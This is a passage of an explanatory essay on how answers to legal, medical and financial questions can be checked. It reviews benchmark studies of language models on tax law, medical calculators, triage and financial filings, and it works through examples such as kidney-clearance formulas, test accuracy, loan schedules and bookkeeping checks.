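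Translating a single section into code takes hours, and the French tax code has about 3,500 pages. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) therefore tests language models on writing Catala code. In the paper's sample error, a model's code applies an amount until 31 December 2023, while the human version stops before 1 October. The model's version looks reasonable but could miscalculate benefits for three months.

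A careful human translation can also disagree with practice. Bae wrote a program that decides whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, and compared its results with 10,901 annual disclosures by listed companies. They agreed in 83–86% of cases. Adding one transitional provision, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, raised agreement to 89–90%. That provision isn't in the main text of the law, so someone could translate the main text perfectly and still miss it. Some of the remaining disagreements may come from companies misjudging their own status.

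### How well language models apply statutes

The usual test is SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a dataset from 2020. It contains nine sections of US tax law and 376 invented cases, of which 276 ask whether a provision applies and 100 ask how much tax someone owes (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*). People have translated all of it into Prolog, a logic programming language, so a program can compute the right answers. SARA's creators edited the sections to remove ambiguity, so a high score shows that a model can read facts and follow rules, but not that it can interpret unclear rules.

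Jurayj and colleagues compared two ways of answering the 100 tax questions. OpenAI's o3 got 56 right to the nearest dollar when it answered directly. When it translated the law and the facts into Prolog for a solver to run, it got 75 right and 15 wrong, and the other 10 programs failed to give an answer. GPT-5 got more questions right by answering directly (76) than by translating (53), but it gave fewer wrong answers when translating (13 instead of 24).

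In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) supplied the human-written Prolog statutes, so the models only had to translate the facts. GPT-5.1 scored 83% on the tax amounts with the Prolog solver and 82% when answering directly. The difference grew when the researchers changed the figures in both the rules and the cases. GPT-5.1 fell to 66% directly but only to 77% with the solver, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70% to 54% directly but stayed at 83–84% with the solver. Part of the original scores may therefore reflect memory of a well-known dataset. Answering directly worked better for conceptual questions, such as whether someone is a dependant. On these, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% directly and 80% with the solver.

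By September 2026, models routinely scored high on tax cases without contradictions. In *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), four of six models came within 10% of the right amount in about 90% of cases or more. The study also tested versions with added contradictions, such as a couple described as filing both jointly and separately. When asked to calculate the tax, the four models declined to answer in at most 15% of these cases and usually returned the original amount without a warning. When asked only whether the facts were consistent, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions.

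That second request checks the precondition with little effort. Withholding the answer whenever the check found a conflict lowered accuracy on clean cases by at most about five percentage points. The check would still miss an omission like the student's second job in the benefit example. These tests used models older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better on both tasks.

### Open texture

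The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers toy cars or roller skates. Hart held that general words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, because nobody who writes a rule can foresee everything it might apply to. He called this feature of language open texture.

Legislators sometimes leave a decision open on purpose by writing a standard such as "reasonable" or "fair". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who find that prescriptive rules are easy to put into code, while provisions that call for judgement need a person. Bae could not fully encode German rules on how many operations of a certain kind a hospital must perform, because some decisions depended on whether there were "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below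 the threshold, the share still entitled to operate rose from 34% to 64% over four years of decisions.

Suppose a lease allows eviction for "unreasonable noise". Recordings can prove that the tenant played the drums at midnight on six occasions, and the lease proves the wording of the clause. Both are useful partial witnesses, but neither shows that the noise was unreasonable.

One argument is that no witness for that claim can exist before a court decides. On Hart's account, existing law doesn't settle cases in the penumbra, so the judge has to choose. Until then, "yes, the landlord can evict you" is neither right nor wrong, so there is no correct answer for a witness to confirm. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, held that even hard cases have right answers, but he accepted that lawyers may be unable to demonstrate them. When they can't, a checker still has no witness to use, even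 if Dworkin is right.

Most legal questions aren't in the penumbra, and precedent keeps shrinking it. Until the 2007 decision in Bowles's case, lawyers could argue about whether a judge's mistake excused a late appeal like his. Now they can cite the decision. If courts have repeatedly allowed eviction for drumming at midnight, and every competent lawyer would read those cases the same way, the answer is settled in practice even though no court has considered this tenant's case.

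The reply is right about ordinary cases, but it doesn't always provide a witness that is easy to check. Someone has to read the precedents and judge whether the facts are similar enough, and asking three lawyers whether they agree costs more than asking one for an answer. In doubtful cases, a lawyer can instead forecast what a court would do. The court's judgment would later serve as the witness, but many disputes settle before a court reaches a judgment.

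### How often lawyers and judges disagree

Judges often disagree in the cases that reach the highest courts. Bowles lost five to four, according to Wikipedia's *Bowles v. Russell*. In the Ninth Circuit's *Washington v. Ryan*, the majority allowed another late appeal by having the trial court enter its judgment again. Five judges dissented, arguing that this evaded *Bowles*. Judges disagree less in general than such cases suggest, because people seldom pay to litigate a question with an obvious answer.

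Experiments avoid that problem by giving everyone the same facts. In a 1974 study, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 federal judges to propose sentences from identical files. For one extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. But judges had unusually wide discretion in sentencing at the time, so the study is weak evidence of how often they would disagree over the meaning of a lease.

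Bae's paper reports two instances of people interpreting the same rules differently. Legally trained people who translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act into code produced different results unless they first agreed on the key terms. Korean companies disagreed about whether the transitional provision also ruled out a further grace period. Either reading could have produced a witness that was easy to check, but the two readings gave different answers in 189 annual disclosures, of which 130 followed one reading and 59 the other.

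Vernie and Grabmair offer a way to find such disagreements before they affect anyone. They had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical conditions. For each pair of versions that they could compare, a solver listed the combinations of facts on which the two differed, and a model rewrote selected ones as short stories for a lawyer to consider. Versions with nearly the same structure still disagreed on many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits police from using AI to categorise people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators are divided on the same point.

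An adviser could run a similar comparison on a user's own facts. If the versions disagree, the facts may present a borderline case, and the user has good reason to see a lawyer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

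## Medical requests

No text can settle what is happening inside a patient the way a statute settles what the law is. A medical answer can quote a guideline about people with similar symptoms, but only an examination, a test or the passage of time can show whether the answer fits a particular patient.

In *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues worked with two clinicians to classify the health questions people ask chatbots. The table gives grades for the main types. The times are rough guesses, and the last two examples are invented.

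| Request | Best available witness | Who could check it, and at what cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about diseases, tests and procedures ("What is an MRI used for?") | Passages from a current guideline or reference work | A careful reader, a few minutes per claim; a clinician for omissions | Partial |
| Cause of symptoms ("I feel dizzy, what's wrong?") | A later test, or the course of the illness | A clinic or laboratory, minutes to weeks | Delayed if a good test exists, otherwise partial or none |
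| Urgency ("Is this an emergency?") | The path through a published triage flowchart | The user, minutes; a nurse for doubtful steps | Partial |
| Treatment ("What drug should I take?") | A guideline's recommendation, with each condition matched to a fact about the patient | A doctor or pharmacist, ten minutes or more | Partial |
| Lifestyle ("Will quitting salt help?") | A guideline passage, then the user's own measurements | The user, minutes for the passage and weeks for the measurements | Partial |
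| Reading a result ("Is my potassium normal?") | The range printed on the report | The user, a minute; a doctor for what it means | Full for the comparison, partial for the meaning |
| Reading a bill ("Why do I owe 340 dollars?") | Each charge matched to the visit and the insurance terms | The user, half an hour | Full for the sums, partial for the rest |

A laboratory usually sets its "normal" range to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it. A healthy person who has 20 unrelated tests has about a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95²⁰). A patient can therefore check that a result is abnormal by comparing it with the printed range, but this doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Similarly, a patient can add up a bill and compare it with the insurer's terms, but whether the clinic chose the right billing code may depend on what the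 doctor did during the visit.

### A kidney calculation

Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so doctors often estimate how well the kidneys work before they choose a dose. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of a waste product, creatinine, each minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

Weight is in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). For women, doctors multiply the result by 0.85. A 70-year-old man of 60 kg with a creatinine of 1.5 has a clearance of (140 − 70) × 60 / (72 × 1.5) = 4,200 / 108, or about 39 millilitres per minute.

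The witness for a medical calculation is the formula with the inputs filled in and a note of where each input came from. Checking the arithmetic takes as long as doing it, but the witness saves the several minutes it can take to find the right formula and the latest creatinine in a long medical record, since confirming them takes seconds.

The clearance has a full witness only if the request specifies which weight to use. Suppose the man weighs 90 kg and is 163 cm tall. His actual weight gives a clearance of 58. The ideal weight for his height, 59.6 kg, gives 39. A common compromise, the ideal weight plus 40% of the excess, gives 47. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases. The formula also assumes that creatinine is stable, so it can mislead if the man's kidneys began to fail yesterday.

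If a drug's label advises against using it below 30, anyone can confirm that 39 is above the limit. Whether to prescribe the drug also depends on how much the man needs it, what else could treat him, and which side effects he is willing to risk. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who scores 6 for stroke risk and 3 for bleeding risk, both high. The stroke score is a reason to prescribe a blood-thinning drug, and the bleeding score is a reason for caution. Each score has a full witness, but neither includes a rule for weighing a stroke against a bleed.

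### How well models calculate

The usual test is *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Each question comes with a patient's notes and requires one of 55 medical calculators. The model has to find the inputs in the notes and compute the result. The benchmark allows an error of 5% for formulas and none for scores that add up points.

The benchmark's own answers contained many mistakes. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) compared all 55 calculators with clinical sources and found more than 20 errors. One program misspelled "liver disease", so patients with the condition got no points for it. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) estimates that at least 27% of the original test answers were wrong or impossible to compute. Those answers lowered the measured accuracy of leading models by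 16 to 23 percentage points.

Much of the remaining difficulty came from having to remember formulas, which doctors look up. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to the prompt, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 52% to 82%. The 61 models in Warner, Grandhi and colleagues' *Medmarks* (2026) averaged 44% without a calculator tool.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent score on the corrected benchmark, 86.7%. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each calculator from published rules, a small model extracted the inputs from the notes, and the program did the arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored practically the same, 86.2%, by writing and running its own code. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates the attainable score at about 95–97%, assuming GPT-5.2 would solve every case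 the weaker GLM-4.6V had solved. The best models of late 2026 may already be close to that.

Of the 146 wrong answers that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 80 involved a wrong input and 66 a fault in the program or a mismatch with the benchmark's conventions. One program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone and recommended 4.89 mg of the replacement drug instead of 6.03 mg. A witness that included the conversion line would have exposed this mistake, because the wrong steroid would have appeared in that line.

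A wrong input can be harder to recognise. In another case, a man with chest pain had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The benchmark counts high cholesterol as another risk factor because he took the drug, which raises his heart risk score from 4 to 5. The model didn't count it, and the benchmark marked its answer wrong. But doctors also prescribe atorvastatin to people with diabetes whose cholesterol isn't high, so the drug alone doesn't prove that his was. If an answer listed "high cholesterol, inferred from atorvastatin" among its inputs, a doctor who knew the patient could confirm or correct it in seconds.

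MedCalc-Bench questions also name the calculator, whereas doctors are more likely to ask how high a patient's stroke risk is. Zhao and colleagues tested an existing system on questions like this where one calculator needs another's result, and the system didn't find a single valid calculator. For such requests, the choice of formula is part of the answer, and correct arithmetic doesn't show that the choice was right.

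### Diagnosis as a search

A doctor looking for the cause of a symptom starts with many candidates and rules them out with questions, examinations and tests. The search may be long even when the right answer is easy to confirm. For example, a sore throat has many possible causes, but a laboratory can grow streptococcus bacteria from a swab. Diagnosis resembles factoring a number in this respect, except that the witness comes later, from a laboratory or a scanner, and can be wrong.

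Two numbers describe how often a test is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Most tests are imperfect on both measures. In the terms used for checkers, a test with perfect specificity would be sound, because a positive result would never be wrong, and a test with perfect sensitivity would be complete.

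Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of the people who take it have the condition. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, 5% also test positive, which makes 495. So only 90 of the 585 people with a positive result are ill, or about 15%. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure:

P(ill | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

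If a doctor has already examined a patient and puts the chance of the condition at 50%, the same positive result raises it to 95%. Someone who sees only the laboratory report can't tell these situations apart. To judge how strongly a positive test supports the diagnosis, a checker also needs to know how likely the condition was beforehand, which often depends on the symptoms the patient described.

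If the test's errors are independent, a second positive result would raise the 15% to about 77%. But whatever caused a first false positive, such as an antibody from another infection, may also cause a second. The repaired version of casting out nines avoids this problem by drawing a new random prime each time, but blood tests have no equivalent.

Some tests come close to proving a diagnosis, such as an X-ray that shows a bone in two pieces. A clear X-ray is weaker evidence that the bone is intact, since a fine crack may not show up for days.

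### Conditions that doctors define by symptoms

Much of psychiatry has no decisive test. Paruchuri and colleagues note that diagnosis there relies on patients' own reports instead of biological markers. Depression is a typical example. The PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire, asks how often a person has had each of nine problems in the past two weeks and scores each answer from 0 to 3. The total has a full witness, because anyone can add the nine scores.

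A diagnosis of major depression has only a partial witness. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. A program can count the symptoms, but a clinician has to judge whether they cause significant distress or impairment and whether something else, such as a drug or another illness, explains them better. If two psychiatrists disagree, no laboratory test will show which of them was right.

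The same is true of some conditions outside psychiatry. Doctors diagnose migraine from the patient's description of the headaches and use brain scans only to rule out other causes. Conversely, a blood test can show that an underactive thyroid is contributing to someone's low mood.

### The outcome nobody sees

If a woman with a sinus infection takes an antibiotic as advised and is well within a week, her recovery doesn't show that the advice was right, because she might have recovered just as fast without the drug. Checking would require observing the same woman in the same week without it, which is impossible.

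A trial can't show whether a drug helped a particular patient. Suppose a trial shows that a drug reduces the number of people who have a heart attack within five years from 10 in 100 to 6. If 100 people take it, 94 will have no heart attack. About 90 of them would have had none anyway (assuming that the drug never causes one), and nothing distinguishes those 90 from the four whose heart attacks the drug prevented. The trial is good evidence for recommending the drug to people like these, but no later event will confirm that the advice was right for any one of them.

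Even comparing groups requires a lot of data. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2026 trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, where 52 clinicians had help from a language model and 51 did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of about 4,700 patients in the first group and 2.0% of about 4,650 in the second. After statistical adjustment, the results were compatible with the model's help changing the odds of failure by anything from a 45% decrease to an 8% increase.

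Some treatments allow a better test. If a patient has steady arthritis pain and takes a drug that wears off quickly, a doctor can alternate the drug with a placebo for several periods and compare the patient's pain on each. This doesn't work for surgery or for drugs that prevent a rare event. Occasionally a treatment works so fast that nobody needs a comparison, as when a person unconscious from low blood sugar wakes up minutes after receiving glucose.

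Even someone who could see both outcomes might not know which treatment was better. One patient would accept two months of nausea for a few extra months of life, and another would refuse. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options. Such comparisons need a standard of good treatment, which is usually expert judgement or a guideline when there is no witness.

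### Agreement with a guideline

A guideline states which treatment to offer which patients. An answer can quote the recommendation and match each of its conditions to a fact about the patient, such as age, diagnosis or kidney function. A doctor can check the match in minutes. This is a partial witness because it proves that the advice follows the guideline, but not that the guideline is right for this patient.

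Flowcharts make the match especially easy to follow. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides users with a set of 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The witness is the path through the chart, recorded as a list of questions with the user's answers, which a nurse can retrace. In simulated conversations, the system followed a given chart correctly 99% of the time, and the right chart was among its top three choices 95% of the time. Choosing the chart is the riskier step, because correctly following the wrong chart still gives the wrong advice.

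Many recommendations rest on weak evidence. In 2019 Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues examined 2,930 recommendations from the main American heart associations. Only 8.5% had the highest grade of evidence, which requires more than one randomised trial or an analysis that combines several. About 41% had the lowest grade, which includes expert opinion. The European figures were 14% and 55%. A recommendation without a trial can still be right, and some are too obvious to need one, but quoting such a recommendation shows mainly that a committee agreed on it.

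Guidelines also conflict. A blood pressure of 134/84 is high under the American cardiologists' guideline, where the threshold is 130/80, but not under the European one, where it is 140/90. An accurate quotation can therefore support either a "yes" or a "no" to "Do I have high blood pressure?"

Experts may disagree even when they start from guidelines. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, three physicians used 85 guideline citations to decide how urgently each of 60 described patients needed care. In 24 cases, they accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency as correct. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, later asked another physician about 15 disputed AI answers to these cases. The physician's own choice of urgency fell within the accepted range for only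 six. Disputed answers exaggerate the overall disagreement, but they are also where a user would most want a witness.

### Facts that patients leave out

All of these witnesses depend on the request containing the relevant facts, and patients often don't know which facts are relevant. In one conversation that Paruchuri and colleagues describe, a user asked how to lower a laboratory value and mentioned only later that a clinician had said the value was genetic and not something to act on. An answer to the first message could have quoted a guideline accurately and still been useless. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples of such conversations but don't estimate how common they are.

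A question can also contain a mistaken assumption. About 23% of the messages asking for treatment advice were leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for the user's condition. Some users asked how much of a herb to take for a condition it doesn't normally treat. A chatbot could support its answer with a real source for the dose, but that source wouldn't show whether the user should take the herb. Two clinicians each read 75 leading questions and judged 26 and 28 of them to be about inappropriate treatments, but they agreed on only 18.

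One missing fact can reverse the right answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who describes a symptom too vaguely to judge. If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, the right advice is to seek emergency care at once. If the user reports only a skipped meal and a quick recovery, brief self-care advice may be enough. So the best first reply may be a question and a short safety warning.

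Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared how well language models assess medical scenarios on their own with how well people do when using them. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios and asked what condition might be the cause and where to seek help. Participants used one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right level of care in less than 45% of cases, about as often as the control group.

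Missing facts were part of the problem. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information, even though the participant had the whole scenario in front of them. In 7 of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations or more, but participants often left it out of their final answers. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, and participants were hardly better at picking out the right ones.

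The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, but one of the researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage with newer systems suggest the same problems. The best-known of these, the ChatGPT Health test, found that the chatbot underrated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overrated that of 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home, according to *CARE-Bench*.

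The 51.6% is weaker evidence than it seems. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that it comes from 64 responses to variants of only four cases. The chatbot also had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the chatbot is meant for conversations in which follow-up questions bring out more context. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried the same four cases on six other models. With the original prompt, the models underrated 17% of the emergencies. When they could answer in their own words, they underrated 50%, but every one of those answers recommended same-day care. In 60% of the free-text answers, the urgency depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

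A conditional answer of this kind, such as "Go to the emergency department now if your lips look blue", states its precondition, so patients can supply the missing fact if they can judge it correctly. But AI systems don't always recognise when a fact is missing. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* tested 16 AI agents on decisions based on medical records, including some that the records couldn't settle. All 16 gave definite answers too often in those cases. A short list of the facts that would change the advice might help both patients and AI systems. The participants in Bean and colleagues' trial could have checked such facts on the page in front of them.

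## Financial requests

Banks, lenders and tax offices keep exact financial records, so people can often check an answer against those records. Checking gets harder when the answer depends on future prices or on what the person asking wants.

*From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) sorts the financial conversations of ChatGPT and Gemini users in the United States and India by what the user was trying to do. The table grades the main types and adds forecasting. All examples but the last come from the paper, and the times are rough guesses.

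| Request | Best available witness | Who could check it, and at what cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a fact ("What is the early repayment charge on my mortgage?") | The clause or published figure, with its date | The user, two minutes | Full if one current document settles it, otherwise partial |
| Calculating from one's own figures ("What would be the tax for this salary?") | The inputs, the rule and each step | The user with a spreadsheet, minutes; an accountant for missing facts, an hour | Full if the request gives every input, otherwise partial |
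| Resolving a payment problem ("I was charged twice") | Both entries on the statement, and the receipt | The user, five minutes; the bank for what happened, days | Partial |
| Comparing products ("Barclays vs Santander cashback") | Each provider's current terms, applied to the user's spending | The user, ten minutes | Full for the cost, partial for the choice |
| Choosing the best product or strategy ("Should I refinance?") | A proof that no listed option does better under stated assumptions | A program, seconds; nobody for assumptions about the future | Partial |
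| Planning ("Plan my retirement") | A year-by-year projection with its assumptions | A spreadsheet, seconds; an adviser for the assumptions, an hour or more | Partial |
| Forecasting ("Will this share go up?") | The later price | Anyone, a minute, after months or years | Delayed for the prediction, in practice none for the skill behind it |

If a hotel guest finds the same charge of 180 twice on a card statement, the statement and the receipt together prove that there are two entries for one stay. But one entry may be a hold, an amount that the hotel reserved at check-in and will release within days, so the guest may have to wait to see whether it disappears. For the question "Is this transaction fraud?", the cardholder has the best evidence, because the bank can name the shop that took the money but the cardholder knows whether they bought anything there.

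Comparisons often depend on one unknown number. Suppose one card pays 1% cashback and costs 3 a month, and another pays 0.5% and is free. Someone who spends 400 a month gets 4 − 3 = 1 from the first card and 2 from the second. Above 600 a month, the first card is better. An answer that includes this threshold stays useful even if the user has misjudged their spending.

### A loan and its repayment schedule

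Suppose someone borrows 200,000 at 6% a year over 30 years and asks for the monthly payment. The lender charges 0.5% of the remaining debt each month, so the payment is

200,000 × 0.005 / (1 − 1.005⁻³⁶⁰) ≈ 1,199.10.

The witness is a repayment schedule with one row per month. In the first month the interest is 1,000.00, so the other 199.10 of the payment reduces the debt to 199,800.90. In the second month the interest is 999.00 and the debt falls to 199,600.80. A spreadsheet can fill in the other 358 rows in seconds. The final balance is zero after the lender adds about 1 to the last payment to correct for rounding.

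A larger payment would make every later balance smaller, so only one payment can bring the final balance to zero. Small errors in the payment become obvious by the last row. A payment of 1,200 is only 0.90 too high, but it would overpay the loan by about 903. Someone who has the formula can calculate the payment as quickly as they can check it. The schedule helps people without the formula, because they only need to understand that each month's interest is 0.5% of what they still owe.

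The schedule depends on how the answer interprets "6%". At 0.5% a month, a debt without repayments would grow by 6.17% in a year. If the contract sets the growth over a year at exactly 6%, the payment is about 1,179. The first row of the schedule shows which interpretation the answer used, and the borrower can compare it with the contract.

A schedule alone can't answer "Should I refinance?" After five years the borrower owes about 186,100. Suppose a new loan at 5% for the remaining 25 years costs 1,088 a month, with 5,000 in fees. If she sells the house after two years, she saves about 3,700 (2,667 in payments and 1,041 in lower debt), which doesn't cover the fees. If she stays for five years, the lower payments alone save about 6,700, which does. Two schedules are enough to prove these figures, but not to establish how long she will stay or whether rates will fall to 4% next year, making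 it better to wait.

### What bookkeeping catches

Merchants have used double-entry bookkeeping to check their records since the Middle Ages. It records each transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, so total debits must equal total credits. For example, a shop that pays 500 for stock debits its stock account and credits its cash account. If a clerk writes 540 on one side and 450 on the other, the totals differ by 90. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so an accountant who sees a difference divisible by nine may look for a swap first.

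Checking whether the books balance is complete but unsound, like casting out nines. Correct books always balance, but so do books in which the clerk forgot a sale, entered it twice, chose the wrong account or wrote the same wrong amount on both sides.

Bank reconciliation compares the books with a record that the clerk doesn't control. Suppose the books show 8,200 in the bank and the statement shows 8,650. A cheque for 500 hasn't reached the bank yet, and the clerk hasn't recorded a bank fee of 50. Subtracting 500 from the statement and 50 from the books gives 8,150 both times. The comparison reveals forgotten payments, duplicates and wrong amounts, but not a rent payment that the clerk recorded as repairs, because the statement shows only that the money left the account.

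A false invoice can pass both checks. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a company she secretly owns to bill her employer 3,000 for cleaning that nobody did. She debits the cleaning account and credits cash, and the bank statement shows a matching payment, so every total agrees. Many businesses therefore pay an invoice only if it matches an order and a record of delivery, and they have different people produce the three documents so that no one person can invent them all.

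A household can use similar checks on a chatbot. If someone uploads a bank statement and asks "Where is my money going?", the amounts in each category of the answer should add up to the total on the statement. This check catches a missing transaction but not a restaurant bill listed under "groceries".

### What an auditor adds

An auditor, an accountant from outside the business, can pick entries at random and trace each one to evidence beyond the books, such as a contract or a manager who saw the work done. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 invoices are false. A random sample of 60 has about a 45% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. If only one invoice is false, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. A clean sample of that size is good evidence that false invoices are rare, but poor evidence that there are none. Auditors also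 examine the largest items individually, because an error in just one could matter.

An auditor can check a bank balance or an unpaid bill by asking the bank or the customer to confirm the amount. In 2003 the accounts of the Italian dairy group Parmalat included almost 4 billion euros at Bank of America. The auditors had a letter confirming the balance, but in December the bank announced that the account didn't exist and the letter was a forgery. A confirmation is therefore much stronger if the request and the reply go directly between the auditor and the bank. Confirmations are less useful for finding hidden debts, since an auditor won't know to write to a lender the books don't mention.

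### Tests on tax returns

A tax return is mostly arithmetic, so it should be easy to check. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave language models all the facts for 51 invented US federal returns and compared the results with those of a conventional tax program. A return counted as correct only if every line they compared matched to the dollar. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of the returns right.

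Some of the errors were tiny. For a single parent with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the percentage rates and got $2,789. The official instructions require a lookup table for incomes below $100,000, and the table gives $2,792 because it lists the tax on the midpoint for all incomes between $26,000 and $26,050. If the answer had to cite a row of the table, a user could catch this mistake in a minute.

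Newer models do only slightly better on their own. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima et al., 2026) tested models on returns for the 2025 tax year. GPT-6 got 38% right unaided and 66% with web search. It got 100% when it first turned the forms and their instructions into a program with a separate function for each box. The researchers ran the program on a few worked examples, and GPT-6 rewrote any function that gave a wrong result. These repairs didn't use the test returns. The test returns covered only about 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take, so a perfect score doesn't prove the program is right for everyone.

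Reference answers can also be wrong. The researchers had an AI agent compare 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions. The agent proved 43 pairs equivalent and, for each of the other seven, found an input on which the two functions differed. Opus was wrong in six of these cases. The reference was wrong in the seventh, where it gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

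A taxpayer can't use TaxCalcBench's check because, as Bock and colleagues point out, the US tax agency has no answer key. Entering the same facts into commercial tax software is a close substitute, but it repeats the whole calculation. Simpler tests catch some errors. For example, Bae checked that the tax before credits never falls as wages rise. A user can test this by asking for the tax on wages of 50,000 and 51,000 and comparing the answers. This test resembles Blum and Kannan's program checking, but it would miss a calculation that is 10% too high at every income.

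A user can also ask twice and accept an answer only if both attempts agree. When Jurayj and colleagues applied this rule to GPT-5's direct answers, wrong answers fell from 24 in 100 to 9, but the rule also rejected three correct answers, leaving 18 questions unanswered. They also estimated what errors and refusals would cost, counting overpaid tax in full, a 20% penalty on large underpayments and $270 for each refusal. OpenAI's o3 would have cost an average of $6,432 per case when answering directly. GPT-5 made about half as many errors but would have cost only $299, so the number of errors is a poor guide to their financial cost.

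The closest thing to a full witness for a tax return is a trace from the taxpayer's facts to each field. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* produces one with 3,142 rules, each of which ties a field to an official source. An accountant validated every rule. *TaxLab* tests AI agents on 55 invented cases, in which they also have to ask a simulated taxpayer for missing facts. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of cases, the highest share of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right in 81.8% of cases but every key field right in at most 64.0%, so in more than one case in six, someone who checked only its refund figure would have missed at least one wrong field.

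Corporate tax questions involve more legal research. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* uses a language model to grade answers against checklists written by tax professionals. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 78% with partial credit, but only 49% of its answers passed every check. The best score was 88% for calculations and 71% for both disputes and working out which rulings apply. The benchmark also tests whether the cited sources are real, but an answer whose sources are all invented can keep 70% of its score. A user could look up the sources, but writing the checklist would take the tax expertise they were seeking.

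### Tests on company filings

Listed companies publish their accounts, so anyone can check a figure from them if the answer gives its location. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested AI agents on 500 figures, each traceable to one cell in a source document. Claude Opus 4.5 found 90.8% of them with access to a financial database and 19.8% with web search alone. The web score was low partly because the search tool returned only snippets, and the researchers work for the company behind the database. A language model judged whether each answer matched the expected figure. A user can make the same comparison in a minute by opening the filing, and a protocol like Proof-Carrying Numbers could automate it. The user also needs to check the period, because companies name their financial years differently.

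Analysts' questions usually require several figures and a method. For *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), finance professionals wrote 928 questions, each with a list of steps that earn points. One question asks how fast yearly subscription revenue would grow at the online learning company Udemy if existing customers spent 97% as much as before and new ones added 25 million dollars. The steps are to find the current figure (527.20 million dollars), take 97% of it (511.38), add 25 (536.38) and calculate the growth, which is 1.74%. A reader can check these steps in minutes. But the 97% and the 25 million are assumptions in the question, so the check doesn't show that revenue will grow by 1.74%. Two language models graded the answers of ten AI systems, and the best system earned 58.8% of the points.

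Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* uses three language models to grade answers and gives no credit to an answer that gets an essential fact wrong. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 65.4%. By task, the highest score from any model was 85% for analysing earnings but 35% for building financial models.

Every question in these tests has a definite answer, because the test writers removed those that didn't. For *FinFIRST*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) kept fewer than one in ten candidate questions after checks that included having a second expert solve each one from scratch. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle a question without a definite answer, such as "Should I refinance?"

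### When "best" can be proved

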